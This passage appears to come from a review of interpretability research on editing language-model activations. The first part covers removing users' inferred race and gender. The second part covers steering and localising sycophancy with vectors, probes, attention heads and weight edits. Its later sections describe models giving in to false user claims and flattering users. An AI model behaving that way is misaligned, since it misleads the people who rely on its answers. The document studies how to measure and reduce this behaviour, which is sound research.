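| Matching the group averages | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| The paper's own method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a fixed direction changed the model's preference in most cases but made the original gender easier to detect. The edit probably pushed men's activations far to one side and women's far to the other, so their new positions revealed the original gender. The paper's own method hid the original gender better, but it also removed some information about profession and made the generated text much less natural. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the unedited model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97.

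All these edits swap one gender for another, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved everyone to a midpoint, so the figures don't apply to hiring. The edits do show that a changed answer isn't enough to conclude that the information has been removed.

### Steering towards a stated identity

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández studied the user's own identity and what happens when stereotypes contradict it, such as when a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, the user introduces themselves, with or without stating an identity, and then asks for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with an extra category for "no information", and applied them later in the conversation.

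When users did not state an identity, the models often inferred one from stereotypes. After six stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked a question such as "What is my race?", the models' answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

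Users who stated their identity were classified more accurately, but the probes still sometimes followed stereotypes instead. When users said they were women but discussed stereotypically male interests, Llama's probe classified them as men 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes had a stronger effect on Gemma, whose probe usually classified users by the stereotype when they said they were White and then discussed stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests.

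The researchers then steered each model towards the user's stated identity. They multiplied the probe's weights for that identity by a constant and added the result to the activations at several layers. For men with stereotypically female interests, this raised the share of Gemma's answers that treated the user exclusively as male from 46% to 81%. The requests never mentioned gender. One, for example, asked for a story about the user's favourite hobby.

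They also checked which group the model gave the highest probability as the ending of a sentence like "I think the gender of this user is". They report that after steering, this was the user's stated group in more than 77% of conversations. Their detailed results include several lower figures, such as 53% for non-binary users of Llama with stereotypically male interests.

Steering a model towards a user's stated identity corrects a mistaken guess about that identity, but it doesn't stop identity from affecting the answer. If a model recommends different salaries to men and women, steering it towards "male" for a man will make it give him the men's figure more reliably.

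Steering towards "no information" when the user had not stated an identity was the closest this study came to removal, and it mostly failed. In several cases the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often afterwards. For example, OLMo 2 7B's rate of such mentions on stereotypically Black topics rose from 33% to 44% of answers. Exceptions included small drops for gender in Gemma.

The method may have failed for two reasons. First, steering with a fixed vector leaves the differences between users in place. Second, the probe learned "no information" from introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions". Steering activations towards such an introduction does not necessarily undo an inference that the model draws several turns later from a mention of miso soup.

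Increasing the constant did not help either. Gemma's story about a man's hobby first became more emphatically male, then broke down into repeating a phrase about a "successful son" over and over.

### Finding the signal of an implied identity

Yan and colleagues tried actual deletion in their film conversations, which only hint at the user's identity. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote matched five-turn conversations. One version had a cue in every user turn, such as a food, a hobby or a piece of slang, and the neutral version had filler in the same places.

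They measured changes in the recommendations by comparing the films' plot descriptions, which picks up any change of theme, and by calculating the share of films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the cued group. To check the tags, one researcher labelled 90 of the films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels matched 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age, so the results for age are less reliable.

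To choose where to edit, Yan and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the final token's activation at one layer from the cued conversation into the neutral one and checked how the probabilities for the next token changed. The layer's score is

1 − (distance from patched to cued probabilities) / (distance from neutral to cued probabilities)

If the neutral and cued probabilities are 0.4 apart and patching layer 20 reduces the difference to 0.1, the layer scores 0.75. A high score means the activation at that layer is enough to reproduce most of the cue's effect on the first token of the reply.

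Yan and colleagues measured the distance between the cued and neutral activations in each pair of conversations at the ten highest-scoring layers. The correlation between this distance and the change in the recommendations reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. It was at most 0.34 for White cues, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations. This ties the activations to behaviour more closely than a probe can. But the difference in activations may reflect what the user talked about as much as who the user seems to be, and they say their design can't separate the two.

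They then wrote conversations of four turns with cues to two attributes, such as two for race and two for gender. They tried to rebuild the effect of both cues on the activations from the effects of each cue alone:

effect of both cues ≈ a × effect of the race cues + b × effect of the gender cues

The fit is 1 minus the relative error, which is the length of the difference between this sum and the actual effect, divided by the length of the actual effect. The fits given earlier were 0.646 with single-cue effects from the same scenario and 0.095 with those from another. The effects of race and gender cues therefore add up fairly well within a conversation, but the effect of a race cue is a very different vector in a conversation about Kwanzaa than in one about something else.

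This limits any edit that uses one direction for all conversations. Averaging the effects over 50 scenarios keeps only what they have in common, so the edit can't remove the parts specific to individual scenarios.

### Deletion and reversal

Yan and colleagues built their directions by this kind of averaging. From the race direction they subtracted whatever lay along the gender direction, and vice versa, in the hope of deleting one attribute and sparing the other. They then edited the activations in two-cue conversations with

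h' = h − α(v·h)v

where α is the strength. At strength 1 this is ordinary projection, or exact deletion. They tried strengths from 0.5 to 5.

At strength 5, a component of 2 becomes 2 − 5 × 2 = −8. The edit reverses the component's sign and quadruples its magnitude rather than deleting it. In effect, this steers the model away from the cue, and more strongly when the cue is stronger.

The distinction matters because most of the success came from high strengths. Three models, three pairs of attributes and two targets per pair make 18 settings. At the best strength for each, films tagged with the target attribute fell significantly in seven. All seven falls came at strengths between 2 and 5. The table gives the change in the share of tagged films in percentage points, where 20 points is one film out of five:

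| Model | Cues present | Cue targeted | Exact deletion | Best strength | "Ignore demographics" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | race, gender | race | −1.7 | −3.0 (strength 2) | +2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | race, gender | gender | −0.9 | −16.9 (strength 5) | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | gender, age | gender | −0.5 | −3.9 (strength 5) | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | gender, age | age | −1.1 | −2.4 (strength 5) | −2.4 |
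| Qwen3 8B | race, gender | race | −1.9 | −9.2 (strength 5) | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | race, age | race | −5.9 | −13.0 (strength 4) | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | gender, age | gender | +1.8 | −3.0 (strength 5) | +0.7 |

With exact deletion, only three of the 18 settings showed a significant fall. The largest was 5.9 points, less than a third of a film per list. Mistral's fall of 16.9 points for gender, the most impressive result, was only 0.9 points with deletion and was not significant. The count of seven significant falls at the chosen strengths may also be too high, because the researchers picked the strength with the largest fall in each setting, which favours chance results.

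Deleting the average direction therefore had little effect, and most of the change came from reversing it. The edit may still be useful, since a user who gets less stereotyped films may not care how. But it is poor evidence that the average direction carries most of the cue's influence, because if it did, setting it to zero should have been enough.

High strengths also changed the recommendations in ways unrelated to the cue. Under exact deletion, 76% to 89% of the recommended films matched those of the unedited model, compared with 39% to 59% at strength 5. Random directions, scaled to make an equally large change, also shifted the films' themes at strength 5. They did not reproduce Qwen's falls in race-tagged films, so those falls depend on the learned direction. General ability changed little, with accuracy on 500 MMLU questions falling by at most 0.6 points under deletion and 2.8 points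 at strength 5.

The edit barely changed the other attribute in three of the seven successful settings. In Mistral, one gender edit cut gender-tagged films by 16.9 points and changed race-tagged films by only 0.4. Mistral's other gender edit and Llama's race edit were similarly selective. The edits in Qwen were much less selective. Its race edit cut race-tagged films by 13.0 points and age-tagged films by 10.4. In conversations about gender and age, its gender edit cut age-tagged films by 12.8 points but gender-tagged films by only 3.0.

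Whether the edit or the prompt works better depends on the measure, and neither was reliable across models. Yan and colleagues emphasise the change in theme, which in Qwen was up to 9.2 times larger with the edit at strength 5 than with the instruction to ignore demographics. Almost any change away from the stereotyped list counts as an improvement under this measure, and the edit changes a great deal at strength 5. On tagged films, the prompt did better in Llama for gender and age, reducing them by 5.4 to 7.6 points in four settings where the edit did not reduce them. But in Mistral, the prompt increased gender-tagged films in both conversations that contained gender cues.

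Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a probe could still identify the user after the edit. At any strength other than 1, it almost certainly could. A strength of 5, for example, turns components of 2 and 5 into −8 and −20, and a retrained probe can undo this rescaling just as it can undo a soft filter.

The edit may leave an unedited copy of the activation in the model. It changes the activation just before the normalisation step that follows attention, but in common implementations of these models, the residual stream bypasses that step. Unless the code overwrites the activation in place, the edit affects only the input to the rest of that layer, and later layers still receive the original.

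### Possible reasons for the different results

Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated a bias with an edit that sets a direction to its midpoint, while Yan and colleagues achieved little with one that sets a direction to zero. Their experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out:

| | Karvonen and Marks | *Reading Between the Prompts* | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity | A job candidate's | The user's | The user's |
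| Source of identity | Name and pronouns, or one college | A statement, stereotyped interests, or both | Four or five varied cues |
| Answer | Yes or no | Open text | Five film titles |
| Edit | Both groups moved to the midpoint | Steering towards a chosen group | Deletion or reversal |
| Where | Every layer and token | Several layers | Two to six layers |
| Models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion | 7 to 8 billion |

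Whether the identity is stated or implied probably isn't the main reason. The hiring edit worked on both names and college affiliations, although a name only implies race and a college affiliation implies it even less directly. Yan and colleagues have some evidence that the distinction matters a little. They repeated their edit with directions computed from users who state their identity, and in eight of nine comparisons these directions changed the films' themes less than directions computed from implicit cues.

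The variety of the cues is a more likely reason. In the college test, every résumé signalled race in the same way, by listing the applicant as an "Active Member" of a college's alumni network, so one direction could capture much of the effect. Each of Yan and colleagues' conversations mixed different foods, hobbies and phrases, and the low fit between scenarios suggests that these cues have little in common inside the model. Some of the effect may also come from the topics themselves, as in the study of real conversations and salaries.

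The number of attributes is harder to assess. A name and pronouns signal race and gender together, but Karvonen and Marks always removed both rather than removing one and keeping the other. Their edit might have failed the selectivity test that Qwen failed. Yan and colleagues applied their edit only to conversations with cues to two attributes, so they have no result for conversations with cues to only one.

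The form of the answer could matter for two reasons. First, a yes or no takes one token, whereas a list of films takes dozens, and each title can act as a new cue for the next. Yan and colleagues chose their layers by the effect on the first token only. Second, a general shift in behaviour cancels out when the measure is a gap between two groups, as it did when Gemma-3 12B became more lenient, but it is visible in a list of films. Editing can still affect open text, since steering towards a stated identity changed it substantially. However, that steering added information about the user, and none of these three studies showed that deleting it works as well.

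The number of layers edited may matter as much as any of this. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which leaves a feature few chances to return from other tokens. Yan and colleagues edited only two to six layers, which leaves many. Neither group compared the two approaches.

Two experiments would narrow down the causes. The first would apply the hiring edit, at every layer, to the film conversations. The second would keep the hiring decision and vary the cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) has suitable material for this: anonymised résumés set in Singapore, where languages suggest ethnicity and hobbies suggest gender. Across 18 models, Chinese and Caucasian men did systematically better than Malay and Indian women. The résumés are synthetic and their cues are deliberately salient, but they would also test an edit on more than two ethnic groups, for which a single midpoint between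 Black and White is not enough.

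## Steering experiments on user opinion and sycophancy

An edit aimed at a user's opinion has to be more selective than one aimed at race or gender, because an opinion can be evidence for the right answer. The edit should reduce only *sycophancy*, which is agreement at the expense of accuracy or consistency. Most experiments use steering, which is meant to counteract the opinion's influence without deleting the opinion from the activations.

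### How researchers build a sycophancy vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the standard recipe. They take a question with two options and make two copies. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that agrees with the user, and the other ends with the letter of the answer that disagrees. For example, both copies might read "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. Am I right? (A) Yes (B) No", followed by A in one and B in the other. They run the model on both and subtract the second activation at the answer letter from the first. The steering vector is the average over N questions:

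v = (1/N) × Σ [h(question, agreeing answer) − h(question, disagreeing answer)]

Adding v should make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting v should make it less so. The two copies are identical up to the last letter, so subtracting one copy's activations from the other's cancels out the topic and wording. If the agreeing answer is A as often as B, the letters cancel out too.

The vector v also includes agreement itself. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 when the reply agrees with the user, and the second is 1 when the model agrees against its own judgement. A sycophantic reply then has activation (1, 1) and a correct disagreement has (0, 0), so their difference is v = (1, 1). A reply that rightly agrees with the user has activation (1, 0). Subtracting v gives (0, −1), which removes the agreement even though the reply involved no deference.

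Comparing sycophantic replies with correct agreement would give (0, 1), which is deference alone. That comparison needs questions on which some users are right and others wrong. The early experiments used questions about political views and opinions on language research, which often have no right answer.

### The 2023 experiments on Llama 2

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* describes an early experiment of this kind, on the base version of Llama 2 7B. The steering vector came from layer 29 (of 32) activations on 5,000 pairs of texts. In one pair, a PhD student complains that private firms have too much influence on language research, and the answer is "Agree" in one copy and "Disagree" in the other.

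Subtracting the vector improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, and adding it made them worse. For example, adding the vector led the model to answer that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you, while subtracting it led the model to answer that you would be fine. A vector built from opinions had changed answers about facts, which suggested a common cause. A commenter suggested instead that the vector might only change how much the model uses anything earlier in the prompt, because the question always comes last in the training texts.

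A follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, found similar effects in the chat version. It also found that subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors, because the model became more disagreeable in general. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reported the same problem and called it "forced contrarianism". Its steered model used double negatives instead of plainly affirming even uncontroversial truths.

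The follow-up proposed that a fairly concentrated point in the model determines whether it pleases the user or answers honestly, because steering at a single layer changed the outcome. This is weak evidence, since a large enough intervention at one layer can change an answer regardless of how the model produced it.

Panickssery and colleagues then tested seven behaviours more systematically and found that steering changed sycophancy least. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 on 50 new questions. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60. For the model's willingness to accept changes to itself, subtracting the corresponding vector lowered the probability from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding it raised the probability to 0.83.

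### Testing both sides of a question

A lower sycophancy score could mean that the model defers less or that it answers "no" more often. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) separates these two explanations by testing two contradictory claims on each of 25 topics. In each prompt, Buchan tells the model that it is a friend in a casual conversation, presents one claim as the user's view, and asks for a YES or NO. Buchan samples 20 answers per claim from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

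The model was sycophantic on seven topics, meaning that it agreed with each of two opposing claims more than 60% of the time. For example, it agreed that cats are better pets than dogs in 100% of samples and that dogs are better than cats in 95%. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, apparently because it favors books. Testing only the first claim could have made this look like sycophancy.

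The shape of the Earth shows how testing one side can hide damage. The first row below is Buchan's measurement, and the other two are hypothetical edits:

| | Agrees that the Earth is flat | Agrees that the Earth is round |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0% | 100% |
| Edit that removes only deference | 0% | 100% |
| Edit that makes the model reject every claim | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tests only the flat-Earth claim cannot tell the two edits apart, because agreement with it is already at zero and even the worst possible edit would seem harmless.

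Buchan built a vector from the activations at layer 8, just before the model answers:

v = average when the model disagrees − average when it agrees

Adding 2v reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%, and agreement with correct scientific facts by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The figures for correct facts match the results for the five that the model usually accepted at baseline. The model accepted a sixth fact, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, only 55% of the time at baseline, and including it increases the fall to 20%. Agreement with the corresponding falsehoods stayed near zero.

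The vector therefore does not target deference alone. Buchan also rules out a uniform push towards NO, because the two groups started from similar baselines and fell by such different amounts. But this doesn't follow, because similar percentages can hide large differences in how close the model is to changing its answer. *Log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of YES divided by the probability of NO, show this better. Here is an example with made-up values, in which the vector lowers every log-odds by 5:

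| Claim | Log-odds before | Chance of YES | Log-odds after | Chance of YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are better than dogs | 3 | 95% | −2 | 12% |
| The Earth is round | 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 99.3% |

The two starting points are hard to tell apart with 20 samples, but the same push reverses one answer and barely affects the other. Buchan found that a random direction produced a gap of only 7 points between the groups, compared with 75, but a random direction may hardly change the odds of YES.

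Buchan also compared the activations for the two kinds of agreement by finding the ten directions along which each kind varied most. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. About 31% of the steering vector's squared length lay along the sycophantic directions and 33% along the factual ones. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that this vector cannot target one kind separately. He suggests that editing individual attention heads might do so, since *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports better steering there.

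The evidence for different representations is weaker than it looks because the subject matter also differed. The sycophantic topics were mostly preferences about pets, drinks, seasons and the like, while the facts were about subjects such as vaccines and the Moon landing. Activations for such different subjects would vary along different directions anyway. The random splits put every subject in both halves, so they don't control for this. A fairer comparison would check whether agreement about pets and agreement about tea differ just as much.

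The vector did the most harm to correct answers where there was almost no sycophancy to remove, which is the most worrying result for practical use. When Buchan replaced the friendly conversation with a neutral question, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell to 5% without any steering. Adding the vector at half strength then cut agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 70%, whereas the same edit in the friendly conversation had lowered it only to 97%. Each of these figures comes from only about 30 answers.

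These results come from one kind of vector in one small model, which Buchan ran in a compressed 4-bit form. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test whether the method was selective. Buchan does not claim that better-designed vectors would fail in the same way.

### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looks for separate directions for three behaviours. In *sycophantic agreement*, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats it. In *genuine agreement*, the user says 6 and the model agrees. *Sycophantic praise* is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly without a user opinion. Each direction was again the difference between two averages, this time taken at the end of the reply.

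In Qwen3 30B, the main directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise was close to perpendicular to both throughout. Early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, while later layers seem to represent whether it is deserved. Buchan's vector came from an early layer, but using a later layer would probably not have been enough to make it selective, because he found the same problem at layer 16 of 32. He also pooled both kinds of agreement when calculating the vector.

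The researchers then steered the model with each direction. Before steering, it accepted all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding the sycophantic direction made it accept many false claims, and subtracting the genuine direction reduced genuine agreement. Each intervention left the other kind of agreement almost unchanged. Across three models, the intended effect of these two directions was on average 7 to 26 times as large as the largest side effect.

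However, a single direction for "yes" could produce both results. Pushing towards "yes" could raise only sycophantic agreement because genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and pushing towards "no" could lower only genuine agreement because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

A test on 2,451 TruthfulQA prompts is more informative, because both behaviours had room to fall:

| Direction subtracted | Sycophantic agreement (baseline 49.8%) | Genuine agreement (baseline 5.8%) |
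|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −4.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Genuine | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |

Relative to the baselines, the first direction cut sycophantic agreement by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, while the second cut them by 0.4% and 16%, respectively. A single yes-or-no direction could not easily produce these opposite patterns, so they are evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be separated. But the effects are small. A fall of 0.9 points is only about 22 answers, and the model still agreed with misinformation about 45% of the time after the more useful edit.

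### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user insists. In one, the user says that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and Gemma apologises for its correction when the user objects. The opinion conversations follow the same pattern, but the assistant starts from a neutral position.

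They trained probes to detect whether the model had given in, then tested each probe on the other kind of conversation. The scores are AUROC:

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama, and the steering results differed in the same way. Gemma's opinion and factual vectors were similar (cosine 0.84) and almost interchangeable. Llama's were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.11). Its opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while its factual vector could change it by only 19.

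Llama therefore seems to need two vectors. A single vector built from both kinds of conversation reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before the replies deteriorated too much. Separate vectors reduced them to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because adjusting two strengths gives more settings to choose from than adjusting one.

Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the model's reply, when it had already given in or held firm. A classifier given only the words of the reply scored between 0.84 and 0.97, so the text also revealed much of what the probes detected. Aamir and Bin Adil found almost no such signal before the reply in two smaller models. In Baez and colleagues' factual conversations, the user is never right, so they cannot show whether two vectors preserve genuine agreement better than one.

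### Different reasons to agree

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma 2 9B system prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The three modes shared a dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behaviour change, and the corresponding figures were 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance.

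Removing the directions appeared to do little. Projecting them out of the last token's activation at one layer changed the next-token probabilities by less than 7% of the change caused by setting the whole activation to zero. Jain and colleagues infer that the model holds redundant copies of the information, which is plausible because they left the other tokens and layers unedited. But zeroing an activation destroys everything in it, so even an edit that completely removed the persona's influence might cause only a small fraction of that change. Measuring how close the edited model came to the neutral one would show whether removal had worked.

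### Vectors that never targeted sycophancy

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate with a purpose-built sycophancy vector, using philosophical questions where the user states a view. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as an ordinary assistant. Although the role vectors were ready-made, the team used sycophancy questions to choose how strongly to apply them.

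Measured by log-odds, the three roles achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The share of answers that changed gives a different picture:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers without steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Change with the purpose-built vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Average change with the three roles | −9.2 points | −13.0 points |

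By this measure, the role vectors matched the purpose-built vector in Gemma but achieved only 62% of its effect in Qwen. They were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector in both models. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced the log-odds, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the role vectors. A vector that lowers a sycophancy score therefore need not represent sycophancy, and deleting one such direction would leave others that also affect the score.

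Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether Qwen became contrarian, using eight true claims and eight false ones. The Skeptic, Judge and purpose-built vectors each left all 16 answers correct. This seems to conflict with Buchan's results, but eight true claims are too few to tell. A model that rejected 14% of true claims would still have a 30% chance of accepting all eight.

The scoring was also more lenient. An AI grader gave credit if the reply contained the correct fact, even if the model did not say it agreed. A reply could begin "I must respectfully disagree", go on to confirm exactly what the user had said, and still count as correct, whereas Buchan would have counted it as a failure to agree.

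### Better directions, or more of them?

One explanation for Buchan's results is that his vector mixed deserved and undeserved agreement, and that a better vector would affect only the undeserved kind. The TruthfulQA test in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* supports this, although the effect was modest. A second explanation is that sycophancy has several parts, which no single direction can capture. Baez and colleagues' results support this for Llama but not for Gemma, so the number of directions needed may depend on the model. The two explanations could both be right, in which case an engineer would need several directions, each built from a better comparison.

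Neither explanation addresses a limitation of steering itself, which is that it adds the same vector whether or not the user has influenced the model. Suppose the log-odds of YES are the sum of the model's own judgement and the pull of the user's opinion, and the engineer subtracts 5 every time:

| Situation | Own judgement | User's pull | Total | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts something true | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
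| User asserts something false | −4 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Neutral question about something true | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

In the first two cases, the steered model gives the right answer even though the vector is only a crude push towards NO. In the third, there is no pull to cancel, so the model rejects a true claim. This may have happened with Buchan's neutral prompt. A fixed vector works well only if users pull about equally hard, which is unlikely when some state an opinion firmly and others just ask a question.

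Projection could in principle adapt to each case, because it removes only as much of a direction as the activation contains, but it would still need a direction that represents the influence of the user's opinion without also representing justified agreement. The projection tests in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and *Gotta Catch them all* measured whether probes could detect a behaviour and how far next-token probabilities moved, but not whether the edited model still agreed with users who were right.

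## Does finding a feature show where to remove it?

A localised edit requires choosing a location, but researchers disagree about where in a model sycophancy arises. Some trace it to a few attention heads and others to a single weight matrix, while *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) treats it as spanning many layers. Researchers usually edit where a probe detects the feature most accurately, but several results suggest that this method is unreliable.

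### Accurate probes, weak steering

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi and colleagues (2026) compared locations inside two models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They had each model answer TruthfulQA questions, challenged each answer with words such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and counted how often a correct first answer became wrong. They then trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. They probed the residual stream at each layer, each attention head, and the output of each *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

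In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Only a small share of the heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes. Judged by probe accuracy, the residual stream looks like the place to intervene. But steering there, away from the probe's sycophantic direction, made little difference. The table shows the share of correct first answers that the model abandoned:

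| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Selected heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The comparison with random directions matters most for Llama, because almost any disturbance lowered its rate to around 44%. The 7-point falls from steering the MLP or the residual stream are therefore not evidence that those probes identified anything useful. Only the edit to selected heads clearly lowered the rate more than its random control did.

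The evidence for Gemma is much thinner. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which makes it possible to work out the number of answers behind them:

| First answer, then second answer | Gemma, no edit | Gemma, heads steered | Llama, no edit | Llama, heads steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 51 | 59 | 41 | 63 |
| Right, then wrong | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong, then right | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |
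| Wrong, then wrong | 59 | 45 | 59 | 62 |

Gemma's improvement from 40.7% to 34.4% is a difference of only four abandoned answers, which could easily be chance, while Llama's is a difference of 23. The third row is also encouraging. Llama corrected 18 wrong answers after steering, compared with 20 before, whereas a model that had merely become less likely to change any answer would have stopped correcting its mistakes.

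The effect was smaller on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Steering the same heads lowered the two models' rates by 0.9 to 7.6 points, while steering along random directions changed them by at most 2 points. The comparison between locations may also favour heads, because Genadi and colleagues used a grid search to choose the steering strength and number of heads, but mostly steered the residual stream one layer at a time. Steering more layers at once would not necessarily have been better, since steering four of Llama's MLP layers together lowered the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

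### What the probes may have read

A probe accuracy of 99.6% would be much less remarkable if the model had already replied than if the probe predicted what the model was about to do. The labelled conversations include the model's second reply, which opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" in the published example of giving in and "I understand your doubt, but" in the example of holding firm. A probe that reads the activations after those words only has to detect them to tell the two cases apart.

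Genadi and colleagues do not state which token they probed, but there are signs that it came late. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, which hold little beyond the words themselves. Aamir and Bin Adil, who probed two other small models just before the second answer, found almost no signal. An apology doesn't always mean the model has given in, since Gemma sometimes apologised after steering and then repeated its correct answer. Still, the 99.6% accuracy probably comes more from detecting that the model has already given in than from predicting it.

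If so, steering in the residual stream may have failed because a direction that marks the aftermath of giving in doesn't necessarily cause it. Pushing activations along that direction may change the tone of a reply more than its content. The probes on the heads presumably had the same problem, yet steering with them worked in Llama, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Steering a head and deleting from a head

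Attention heads and the residual stream are less separate as locations than the comparison implies. The heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream:

what attention adds = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + ...

Here o₁ is the output of the first head and W₁ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector d to o₁ changes the residual stream by exactly dW₁, so an engineer could get the same result by adding dW₁ directly to the residual stream at that point. Steering through heads therefore worked better in Llama because the probes on the heads led to better vectors, not because the residual stream is impossible to steer.

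The effect of deleting a feature depends on how much of it is already there. Suppose the final token's activation has 5 units along the direction for the user's opinion, 3 from earlier layers and 2 just added by one attention head. Projecting the direction out of the residual stream removes all 5 units, while projecting it out of the head's output removes 2 and leaves 3 for later layers to use. Editing the head's output disturbs the model less, but it works only if those 2 units are the ones that affect the answer.

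### The case for a single matrix

Noël (2026) makes the strongest claim for localisation in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* and a companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*. He examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and, in ten of them, traced sycophancy to the dominant directions of a single MLP weight matrix.

The edit relies on *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a matrix W into simple parts. Each part responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u, and has a strength σ, the singular value:

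Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + ...

The parts are ordered by strength, so the matrix amplifies the first one most. Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 2, and a token's activation has components of 0.6 along v₁ and 0.8 along v₂. The matrix then outputs 6 along u₁ and 1.6 along u₂. Compressing σ₁ by 20% reduces the 6 to 4.8 and leaves the 1.6 unchanged. A token with no component along v₁ would be unaffected, so in this respect the edit is more like a partial projection than steering.

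Compressing the dominant direction reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and more compression reduced it further. Amplifying the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. Noël also proposes a way to choose the layer from the weights alone. He uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which presumably measures how far the dominant direction stands out from the rest. He recommends changes much smaller than 1 divided by this ratio, so if the ratio is 20, the change should be well under 5%.

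The same analysis sorts models into three classes by whether the behaviour is localised, weakly localised or distributed. It correctly predicted that the edit would fail in Mistral 7B v0.3. That prediction could have been wrong, so it was a real test of the theory, but one failure is too few to show how well the classes predict success.

Noël measures sycophancy by *forced choice*, in which the model has to pick from fixed options. For example, a prompt could be "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. Is the answer 5 or 6?", with 5 counting as sycophantic. If the edit merely damaged the model so that it guessed between two options, the sycophancy rate could fall from 100% to 50%. Guessing could therefore explain a fall of 31 points but not one of 77.

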